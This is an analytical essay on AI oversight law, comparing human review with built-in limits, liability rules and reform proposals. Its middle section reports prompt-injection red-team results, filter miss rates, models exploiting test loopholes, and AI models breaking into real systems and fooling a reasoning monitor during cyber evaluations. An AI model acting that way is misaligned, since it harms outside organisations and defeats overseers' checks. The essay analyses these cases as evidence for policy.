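| Errors in the 2,000 cases it passes on | 350 | 100 |
| Errors employees correct | 140 | 40 |
| Errors employees add | 33 | 38 |
| Errors left in total | 393 | 498 |

With a useful measure of confidence, the bank does a fifth as many reviews and ends up with about 100 fewer errors than when employees reviewed everything, but review removes only two of the original 500 errors if the measure is useless. A law on abstention would therefore need to make providers prove that their software is less accurate when it is less confident.

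### What EU law already requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this resilience through backup or fail-safe plans, which can be engineering controls, but Article 15 doesn't require such plans or set any particular limit on what a system may do. For example, software that reliably and accurately suspended 10,000 benefit payments in an hour could comply.

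The European Union's Machinery Regulation is more specific about machines that learn. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, as adopted in 2023, contains three relevant rules:

- The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
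- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, to keep it inherently safe.

Under these rules, a warehouse robot may learn a faster route between the shelves, but it must not leave its permitted area or learn to ignore the sensor that slows it down near people. Another section requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene.

The idea of a movement space also applies quite well to software, because a developer can define which files an AI agent may open, which accounts it may use and which websites it may contact. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for high-risk systems.

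### Limits outside the model and behaviour inside it

Developers can limit an AI's surroundings or try to shape its behaviour. *How we contain Claude across products*, an article by Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes these two approaches. Limits on the surroundings include withholding passwords and blocking network connections. An agent cannot leak a password it never receives, even if a user is careless, an attacker interferes or the model itself misbehaves. Attempts to shape behaviour, such as training, written instructions and filters, make harmful actions less likely but always have some error rate.

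In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that included a request to send out confidential login details. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The company's filters had little to detect because the request came from the user. A block on outgoing connections would have worked without requiring a judgment about anyone's intentions.

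External limits are also easier to test, because the result does not depend on how the AI behaves during the test. Tests of trained behaviour are becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Anthropic has published error rates for several measures of the second kind. The filter in the table is a separate AI model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

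| Safeguard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7's resistance to planted instructions | One attempt | About 0.1% succeeded |
| The same | 100 attempts, adapted each time | 5–6% succeeded |
| Early version of the filter | 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% missed |
| The same | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| The same | 10,000 ordinary actions | 0.4% wrongly blocked |

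The 17% figure is imprecise because the sample was so small. The true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The filter also blocks far more harmless actions than dangerous ones, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At the rates for real cases, the filter would stop 83 of the 100 and also block about 4,000 harmless actions. These false alarms matter little to a programmer, since a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the job, but they would matter a great deal if the blocked actions were people's rent payments.

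Filters can improve quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the filter with artificial examples and shared some that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the filter, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

In another test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three newer Claude models with the filter on, and no attempt succeeded. About 6% of attempts succeeded against an OpenAI model with a similar safeguard. Even after a perfect score on 72 scenarios, the filter could still fail on up to about 4% of new ones, and repeating each scenario ten times does little to narrow that range.

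### What happened to permission prompts

Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer, provides unusually good evidence on human approval. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Many oversight rules are written with this kind of approval step in mind, and the users were mostly programmers who could understand what they were approving.

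Users approved about 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's earlier articles, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may find it easier to judge a whole plan than the latest step in a long series.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and measured their attention directly. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. During each session, a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, replaced one ordinary request on screen. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

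The filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Human approval added almost nothing, because the testers rejected only six of the commands that the filter missed. Together, the two safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, which is still less than 90%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own projects. Data from real use also suggest that the filter works better than manual approval, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter. Users could choose between the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

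Isolating an AI agent reduced the need for human approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries that the computer's operating system enforces. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and it can contact only approved servers. Both are necessary because an agent with unlimited network access could send out any secrets it found, and one with unlimited file access could alter the system and remove its own network restrictions.

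Within those boundaries, the agent can work without asking. Permission requests fell by 84%, so a developer who used to see 50 a day would see eight. Given how much the testers' attention declined, fewer requests might also lead people to read the remaining ones more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

Developers have to configure isolation for each new capability, and it removes access that some jobs need. It can also prevent a company's security software from seeing what the agent is doing. Some risk always remains inside the boundary. Anthropic's product documentation warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and an agent that can edit a project can still damage it.

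In August 2026, Anthropic made the filter the default for most individual and team subscribers. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Test environments that were not isolated

AI companies measure a model's hacking ability by having it try to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during such exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

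Anthropic did not notice the incidents when they happened. It found them by searching the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Two of the affected organisations had not detected the intrusions either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

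The models' training did not reliably make up for the missing barrier. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise. In a simulation based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

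Nobody had put the isolation in place, so strictly speaking it didn't break. Telling a model that it has no internet access is an instruction, whereas the engineered constraint would have been a network with no route to the internet. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

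The OpenAI incident is better evidence that a real barrier can fail. OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but its models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Anthropic also tested which backup safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its newest monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. The Claude Code filter would have stopped two of the three. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. The Claude Code filter avoids this weakness by checking only the user's requests and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations.

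Isolation offers no protection when people deliberately connect a model to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### The specification problem

A programmer can easily turn "spend no more than €500 a day" into code, because the software can add up the payments and compare the total with the limit. "Do not refuse a loan unfairly" is much harder to code, because people disagree about whether fairness means equal approval rates across groups, equal accuracy across groups, or ignoring certain facts about the applicant. Even those who agree on a measure may disagree about how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

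A legislator could replace the vague rule with one that a computer can apply, but each replacement would miss something:

- "The software must not receive the applicant's nationality." It could still discriminate through a related fact, such as the applicant's postcode.
- "The software must stop if one group's approval rate falls below 80% of another's." This could halt fair lending where the groups differ in income, and it would not help an individual whom the software refused because of a typing error.
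- "The software must be unable to refuse anyone." This moves the question of fairness to an employee without answering it.

Precise rules can also control the wrong thing. Anthropic let one of its products contact only approved internet addresses, but an outside report showed that files could still leave through one of them. The isolation worked as intended, but the rule checked where the data was going and not whose account would receive it.

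Permission is another concept that is hard to put into code. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter correctly classified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. If a programmer asks an agent to "clean up" some work, it is unclear whether the agent may overwrite earlier versions. A hard limit that forbids all overwriting would be safe but would sometimes stop the agent from doing what the programmer wanted.

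### Setting and maintaining the limits

Someone has to set, check and update every engineered constraint. People also weaken limits that slow them down, as when the operator of a power press wedges down one of its two buttons. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's text-based version had given it standing permission to run some commands without asking, and many of these permissions were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

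The Machinery Regulation addresses some of these problems by requiring that guards not be easy to bypass and that users be able to test the safety functions where applicable. A similar rule for AI could require a company to test each limit before use and after every significant change, and to prevent the people a limit restricts from switching it off. If the software that enforces a spending cap crashed, payments would have to stop until somebody repaired it, just as a machine must stop when a protective device fails.

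Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up across its products, while parts it had written itself were more likely to fail. A regulator could therefore ask for stronger evidence when a company builds its own barrier.

This work requires skill and care, but not constant alertness. An engineer can spend a morning attempting a forbidden payment and confirming that the bank rejects it, then repeat the test after the next update.

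## What does human review offer besides safety?

Limiting how many payments software can suspend reduces harm, but it doesn't give claimants a hearing or allow exceptions for them. Many people defend human review because it can do both and makes someone responsible for the result. Their arguments support a right to challenge a decision more strongly than they support having an employee approve every decision beforehand.

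Lawyers debate these arguments in terms of a right to a human decision, the idea behind Article 22 of the GDPR. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) rejects each of them as a general basis for such a right. He points out that people choose every system's goals and data, so the right means little unless someone exercises judgment after the system has classified a particular person. His criticism covers decisions that governments make in large numbers and can base on past data, such as bail and welfare. He accepts that machines should not decide questions that have an ethical element or too little data.

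### Dignity and being heard

People need to explain and justify what they do. According to the argument from dignity, an authority that denies them the chance also denies their self-worth, whatever it decides. A claimant who missed an interview because her child was in hospital may lose her benefit even if an official hears her out, but the official will have treated her reasons as worth considering.

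Huq replies that a human decision can be more degrading than an automated one. In an overloaded welfare office, a powerful stranger may discuss the claimant's failings, take a dislike to her and decide her case in minutes. Some people would prefer an impersonal form. He also suspects that the wish for a human listener is a habit that later generations will not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise predicts that the public's preference for human decisions will fade.

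The first reply is a good reason not to force anyone into a human interview, but a weaker reason to refuse one to a claimant who asks for it. A guess about later generations does not help her.

A caseworker who approves files without contacting anyone doesn't give claimants a hearing, however carefully she reads. Even a real hearing can lose much of its value if the person who signs the ruling barely considers it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would then sign or revise the draft. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is hardly enough to read a long transcript. If the referee disagreed with the draft, the department would investigate why. This could help it find faults in the software,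 but it would also give a busy referee a reason to agree.

### Discretion in cases no rule foresaw

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends human involvement as a means to individual justice, which requires deciding a case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier cases. Software trained on past claims may be unable to use a fact that nobody recorded in them. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a student with poor marks. A teacher who talks to the student may discover that they have an undiagnosed learning disability or look after younger siblings, and can then extend a deadline or change the form of assessment.

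Huq objects that people generalise too, and that a designer can give a machine facts about the individual. He sees no general problem with using statistics to make predictions, but he takes the concern more seriously when they are used to decide what someone has already done. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, but only a friend who walks past and sees it has a belief that depends on what the screen is showing. If the screen turns out to be another colour, the owner was unlucky, but something has gone wrong with the friend's eyesight.

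A fraud flag based on the habits of similar claimants is like the owner's bet. The flag would be the same whether or not this claimant had lied, so punishing people because of it gives them no reason to be honest. Huq regards deterrence as the state's concern and not grounds for an individual's complaint. That seems to dismiss the complaint too quickly, because an honest claimant has an obvious objection to losing money over what other people did. But she needs evidence about her own case, which a direct comparison with payroll records could provide without a human reviewer.

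Discretion also makes outcomes less consistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from them. According to research that Huq cites, differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and almost doubled in some places. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

A reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software could still exercise useful discretion. If one case in 500 has circumstances that the rule-makers did not foresee, an ideal reviewer might make an exception only that often. Such cases are hard to find because the unusual fact is probably missing from both the file and the software, and the claimant is most likely to know it.

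### Approval before or appeal after?

Huq describes an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq warns against designing a system around such a case, since officials who correct one error may wrongly overrule the software in other cases. The objection is fair against universal review but weaker against appeals, where the official has new information from the applicant.

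Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions alongside rules that regulate whole systems. They base it on due process, the American constitutional principle that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. They sort possible rights along two lines: precise rules or flexible standards, and procedure or substance. For a refused loan, the four combinations might be:

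- **Procedural rule:** the lender must answer an objection within 30 days.
- **Procedural standard:** the lender must give the applicant a fair opportunity to object.
- **Substantive rule:** the lender may not count a debt that the applicant has repaid.
- **Substantive standard:** the lender may not refuse unreasonably.

A purely procedural right guarantees a reply but not its quality, so an employee could answer every objection on time and never change a decision.

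Whether prior checks or appeals protect more people depends largely on how many people appeal. Suppose the welfare agency's software wrongly flags 300 honest claimants. If caseworkers check every flag beforehand and catch 40% of the errors, they spare 120 people. Suppose instead that nobody checks the flags beforehand, but appeal officers hear from the claimants and correct 90% of the errors that reach them. If a fifth of the 300 appeal, the officers help 54 people, and if half appeal, they help 135. Appeals protect more people only if more than 44% of the wrongly flagged claimants use them. People who are ill, do not read the language well or cannot face the paperwork are likely to be among those who don't appeal.

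Appeals also let the claimant take part, which a check of the file does not. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system.

The main disadvantage of an appeal is delay, because a claimant may miss a rent payment before she wins. Under US law on credit card bills, one of the systems that Kaminski and Urban study, a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing can generally withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. The welfare agency could similarly keep paying anyone who appeals promptly, and its payment software could enforce the rule. Some dishonest claimants would then receive money for longer.

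### Do the people affected value human review?

Experiments suggest that people care whether they can challenge a decision and how much work the human reviewer does, but care little about having a reviewer who is merely present.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) asked 267 people to judge a bank that had refused a loan to a fictional applicant, Kim. The study varied whether the bank explained its decision, whether an employee checked cases where the software had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the refusal. The right to contest clearly made the procedure seem fairer. The employee's checks made no detectable difference, and a further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that they had no effect at all.

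The kind of appeal seemed to matter little. Participants gave similar ratings whether Kim could send new information to the original decision-maker or have a different person reconsider the same facts. Neither made them feel that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a voice was −1.84 without an appeal and only −0.81 when Kim could object and send more information.

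In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate procedures with different amounts of human involvement for deploying police, admitting pupils to a school and deciding where refugees should live.

| Procedure | Average fairness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Official always does their own analysis and also sees the computer's | 5.20 |
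| Official decides without a computer | 4.89 |
| Official usually relies on the computer alone | 4.84 |
| Computer decides alone | 4.64 |

Participants rated the computer alone lowest. Adding an official who usually followed the computer raised the rating by only 0.2 points, while adding one who always did their own analysis raised it by almost 0.6. Participants liked the combination partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Expected accuracy did not explain why they rated the computer lowest, so they seem to have disliked full automation for other reasons. But they rated every procedure above the midpoint of the scale, including the computer alone.

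Both experiments used online volunteers who had nothing at stake, and real applicants may feel more strongly. The American participants also knew how often the official did any analysis, which a claimant can't tell from a letter signed by an official. An agency could therefore gain public approval for a careful review that never took place.

People's approval of a decision process is also an unreliable measure of whether it respects them. Research described by the Rotterdam School of Management found that customers reacted less warmly when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did, and that having a human somewhere in the process did not make up for this. Giving the algorithm a human-like name or face did improve their reaction, although neither gives customers a hearing.

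### Democratic legitimacy

Human officials can also limit the power of the state. A government that needs a caseworker for every suspension cannot cut off 100,000 people overnight. Officials who apply a law can adapt it to new conditions, and their discretion stops legislators from fixing every outcome in advance. Huq accepts that these can be real benefits, but he doubts that an individual right is the best way to secure them, because scattered individuals rarely have the means to restrain a government or a large company. A cap on the rate of suspensions would slow the agency more dependably than caseworkers who approve whatever they see.

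Seeking public consent can make decisions less accurate, as it did in Flint, Michigan. The city had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, it went back to having people decide where to dig, and found defective pipes far less often. The residents had a right to be involved in a decision about their own water, but the change may have left more of them drinking from bad pipes.

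The public had a say in Flint because it could put pressure on the city, not because an employee reviewed the software's output. An unelected reviewer adds little democratic control by signing a form. Voters have more control if they know what the software does and can make their representatives change it.

### Responsibility and the moral crumple zone

A person can feel a penalty and compensate a victim, while an AI system can do neither. Corrêa and colleagues describe this as one of the main arguments for human oversight. The argument shows that somebody must be responsible, but not that it should be the reviewer. The company that built the system and the organisation that uses it can also pay damages, and they have far more power than the reviewer to prevent the next mistake.

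The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the blame falls on a human operator with limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit a woman crossing a road in Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, because Uber had not programmed it to recognise pedestrians who were not at a crossing. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react.

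The employee was partly to blame, because she had been looking down for about six seconds and was allegedly watching her phone. But the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing her, and crash investigators criticised Uber's safety culture. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Chiodo and colleagues say the law did not hold the company accountable at all. That is slightly overstated, because Uber settled with the victim's family.

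Holding a reviewer responsible is fair only to the extent that she could have acted differently. A caseworker who ignores an obvious mistake in a quiet week deserves some blame, but one who has 72 seconds for each file and a manager who discourages overrides deserves much less, even though both signed their decisions.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, goes further, arguing that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues compare vague assurances about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, gave companies an incentive to claim that a human played a role, because it would not have covered some systems in which one did.

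Giving the human more to do can make responsibility harder to assign. If an employee only approves the final output, it is clear who approved it, but the computer's reasons may be obscure. If the employee and the computer exchange questions and answers throughout, the steps are easier to follow, but it is harder to tell which of them caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. The law can reduce its importance by letting victims claim compensation without showing which step went wrong.

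### How liability law divides the fault

The AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers, but Corrêa and colleagues point out that it does not directly regulate who must compensate a victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, sets rules on this for some kinds of harm. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

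Suppose a hospital's AI misses a fracture, the radiologist agrees without looking properly, and the patient ends up with a permanent limp. The three parties would be in different positions:

- **The provider** must compensate the patient if the software was defective. The radiologist's mistake does not reduce the amount, although the provider may be able to recover part of it from the hospital afterwards.
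- **The deployer**, here the hospital, normally falls outside the directive unless it has substantially modified the software. The patient can still sue it under national negligence law, for instance for giving the radiologist too many scans to read. Employers also generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work.
- **The reviewer**, here the radiologist, may face a negligence claim or professional discipline and, in extreme cases, prosecution.

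The provider could still argue that its software was not defective, because it sold it as an aid for radiologists, not a replacement. The directive's introductory notes limit this defence by stating that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts will have to decide whether an instruction to have a radiologist check every scan is merely a warning or part of what makes the product safe.

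The directive also helps victims by requiring courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a patient might be able to rely on this presumption by showing a breach of that article.

The directive does not help most people who are denied a loan or a benefit, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. A rejected applicant has to rely on discrimination law, national negligence law or the GDPR, which allows compensation for damage caused by unlawful data processing. Having a human reviewer can still weaken these claims, because the decision may no longer count as solely automated.

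People who supervise a product for their own use also have less protection. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that American companies can use a human in the loop to shield themselves from liability, partly by making consumers supervise AI they do not understand. Suppose a patient doesn't check a dose calculated by her insulin pump and suffers $100,000 of harm. If a court finds her 30% at fault, most US states would let her recover $70,000, but a minority would give her nothing. The EU directive also allows courts to reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault, so the pump user has less protection when she misses an error than the hospital patient has when a radiologist misses one.

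Tschider proposes shifting liability from the human in the loop to the people outside the loop who design, test and manage the system. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a similar change for self-driving cars.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had worked for several negligent employers, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay a share based on how much it had exposed the worker. Within months, Parliament changed the law to let a victim claim the full amount from any one of them. The difference matters if one company is bankrupt. If a court divided a €100,000 loss between an AI system's provider (60%) and its bankrupt deployer (40%), the victim would receive €60,000 under the judges' rule and €100,000 under Parliament's.

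### What this means for the safety ranking

The hierarchy of controls ranks ways of reducing harm without regard to whether anyone gets a hearing, an exception or an answer. This omission doesn't matter when a train is about to pass a red signal, because nobody needs a discussion before the brakes come on, but it matters much more when the hazard is a wrong decision about a person. Replacing a risk score and its reviewers with a simple payroll comparison, for example, might reduce errors and still leave claimants with nobody to talk to.

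The low rank of human review as a safety control is therefore no reason to abolish appeals, and a claimant's right to a hearing is not evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. A welfare agency that wants both safety and fair treatment has to check them separately. It can check safety by measuring how many wrong suspensions get through. To check fair treatment, it can find out whether claimants know how to appeal, whether the official who hears them has the time and authority to change the result, and whether the written reasons address what the claimant said.

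## What are the proposals for changing the rules?

Most oversight laws require that a person be able to step in, but they don't require proof that this reduces errors. Some proposals would add that requirement. Others would require organisations to use stronger safeguards before relying on a human reviewer.

| Proposal | What the organisation must do | Evidence it must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
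| Institutional oversight | Justify using the algorithm and any human oversight of it | Research or experiments showing that the oversight works | The public, before adoption |
| Whole-system regulation | Design the software, training and workload around what people can do | Tests with users, records of hazards | A specialist regulator |
| State-of-research clause | Keep its safeguards in line with research on how people use AI | Tests of its own oversight, or a checklist that experts have approved | The provider first, then national authorities |
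| Order of priority | Use stronger safeguards before relying on human review | Reasons why stronger safeguards are infeasible or not enough | A regulator or outside assessor |
| Performance threshold | Keep the combined errors of person and AI below a set rate | An audit of its decisions | An independent auditor |

### Institutional oversight

Ben Green (2021) proposes reversing the burden of proof for government algorithms. Before adopting one, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the kind of decision involved, and support any human oversight it plans with empirical evidence. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

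Under the proposal, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm before deciding who will supervise. It can't excuse a poor algorithm by saying that an employee will catch the mistakes. If nobody knows whether employees can catch them, the agency has to find out or do without the software. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, an authority that suspects automation bias has to prove a breach after the system is in use.

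The proposal covers only government, and a bank has no electorate to approve its lending software. Public approval also does not guarantee accuracy, as Flint's search for dangerous pipes showed. A small town might not be able to afford an experiment. It could rely on results from a larger city that uses the same software, but only if caseworkers in both places have similar training and a similar number of files to read.

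### Regulating the person and the machine together

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that legislators should first decide what the human is for. A person at the wheel of an automated truck might be there to correct the software's errors, to preserve a driving job or to take the blame for a crash. Each purpose calls for a different rule, and companies have an obvious reason to present the other two as error correction. If legislators won't choose, they could make companies declare the purpose. A company that defended its answer well might face less scrutiny, and one that refused to answer could be fined.

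The regulator would then set rules for the whole system, including the screen, the training and the employer's working practices. American regulators already do this in three industries, in different amounts of detail:

- **Railways.** The Federal Railroad Administration's rules for train-control displays limit them to seven colours and put urgent information in the centre of the driver's view. Companies must record their assumptions about how people will perform, so that they can later compare them with experience.
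- **Nuclear power.** Since the Three Mile Island accident, certain applicants for reactor permits have had to submit a control room design that reflects the latest research on human performance. The details are in 563 pages of guidance.
- **Medical devices.** Makers of certain devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. The guidance describes good design only in general terms, such as "logical and intuitive to use".

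Regulators may not know enough to write design rules for AI. Railway officials can specify colours because they know what a train cab looks like. Nobody has comparable experience with software that ranks job applicants, and a rule about its screen could be out of date by the time it took effect. The medical device approach reduces both problems because the manufacturer designs the screen and tests it on users, and the regulator only has to judge the tests, which still takes expertise, but less. Crootof and colleagues accept that such costly regulation may be harder to justify where mistakes do not endanger lives.

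Their best argument for regulating more than the software's display and its users' training concerns painkillers. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm's risk score before they prescribe controlled drugs. Appriss, which produces the score, insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgment. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, even if the score is high only because the patient has cancer. Better training or a clearer display would not remove that risk. The law would have to protect doctors who overrule the score for good reasons.

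Distrust can also lead people to disable engineered safeguards. The captain of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer, often ran its unreliable new navigation system in a backup manual mode. That mode switched off the system's built-in safeguards, which made the ship's later accident possible. A regulator who inspected only the safeguards would have found nothing wrong.

Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The draft divided duties between the company that built a system (the provider) and the organisation that used it (the deployer), so nobody was responsible for how the person and the machine worked together. The deployer's only oversight duty was to follow the manual. Article 26 of the final Act addresses part of this criticism by giving deployers oversight duties of their own. Still, neither party has to show that the provider's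 screen and the deployer's caseload together leave the overseer able to catch errors. Chiodo and colleagues likewise find that the effectiveness of human involvement depends on the details of the set-up, and that its failures are often outside the person's control.

### A state-of-research clause

Laux and Ruschemeier would put the missing detail in the technical standards for the AI Act. They propose a clause that refers to the current state of research on automation bias. Preferably, it would refer to research on human–AI interaction in general, to also cover people who trust an AI too little. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep their knowledge of causes and remedies up to date. For example, a company that relied on a warning message would have to reconsider if research showed that such messages don't work.

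The most demanding version would require each organisation to test its own oversight arrangements for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the EU would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system. The cheaper version is a checklist of the bias's causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

The clause reasonably answers the worry that fixed designs date quickly, because the duty changes with the evidence. Its weakness is that the evidence conflicts. For example, a provider could cite whichever experiment on explanations suited its product. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to look closely at who produced the research and to give more weight to public institutions. They also acknowledge that industry may capture the writing of standards.

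They chose standards partly because they thought the EU was unlikely to amend the Act soon. But the EU amended it in July 2026, which suggests legislators could add the clause to Article 14 itself. The clause would then bind companies that choose not to follow the standards. However, the July amendment mostly delayed or relaxed duties, so legislators may have little interest in adding new ones.

### An order of priority

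EU law on machinery and medical devices already makes manufacturers apply safeguards in a fixed order. A legislator could extend that principle to all high-risk AI with a rule such as this: "A provider or deployer may rely on human review to control a risk only if it has shown that safer design and built-in limits are infeasible, or that they leave a risk which review would reduce."

A company selling loan software would then have to explain why its product needs the power to refuse applicants, rather than only approving them or passing them to an employee. Without a good explanation, the company would have to remove that power. An assessor could reject the company's application for approval if it relied on human review without first considering this change.

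Much depends on what "infeasible" means. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) interprets the Act's existing risk management duty through a principle from safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than comparing costs and benefits, but it doesn't require a company to spend without limit for a tiny gain.

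The welfare agency's 30-day wait before a suspension shows the difference. Suppose each of the 1,000 flagged claims, 300 of them honest, pays €800 a month. The wait then costs the agency €560,000 in payments on the other 700 claims and protects €240,000 of income for honest claimants. If the agency simply weighed costs against benefits, it could reject the wait, unless it put a high value on preventing evictions. Under Teichmann's test it would probably have to accept the wait, because a cost 2.3 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

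Regulators would need less design expertise than under detailed rules, because the company has to compare the options. They could also look at what other companies do. If one lender's software can work without the power to refuse loans, a competitor will struggle to claim that this is infeasible. The order would not tie companies to any particular design, provided that they had to repeat the analysis as technology improved. A small firm would have more paperwork, though a cap on daily suspensions may cost it much less than a team of reviewers.

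A more serious objection is that a company might add a built-in limit, declare the remaining risk acceptable and dismiss its reviewers. Some scholars would welcome fewer reviewers. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers keep requiring a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as healthcare and transport, and argues for designing some laws to keep humans out of the loop. Green is very critical of oversight policies but does not think simply removing oversight is the answer.

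Michigan's unemployment agency showed what can go wrong without a human reviewer. Its MIDAS software accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. According to figures Crootof and colleagues cite, 93% of the fully automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The state settled a lawsuit by agreeing to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

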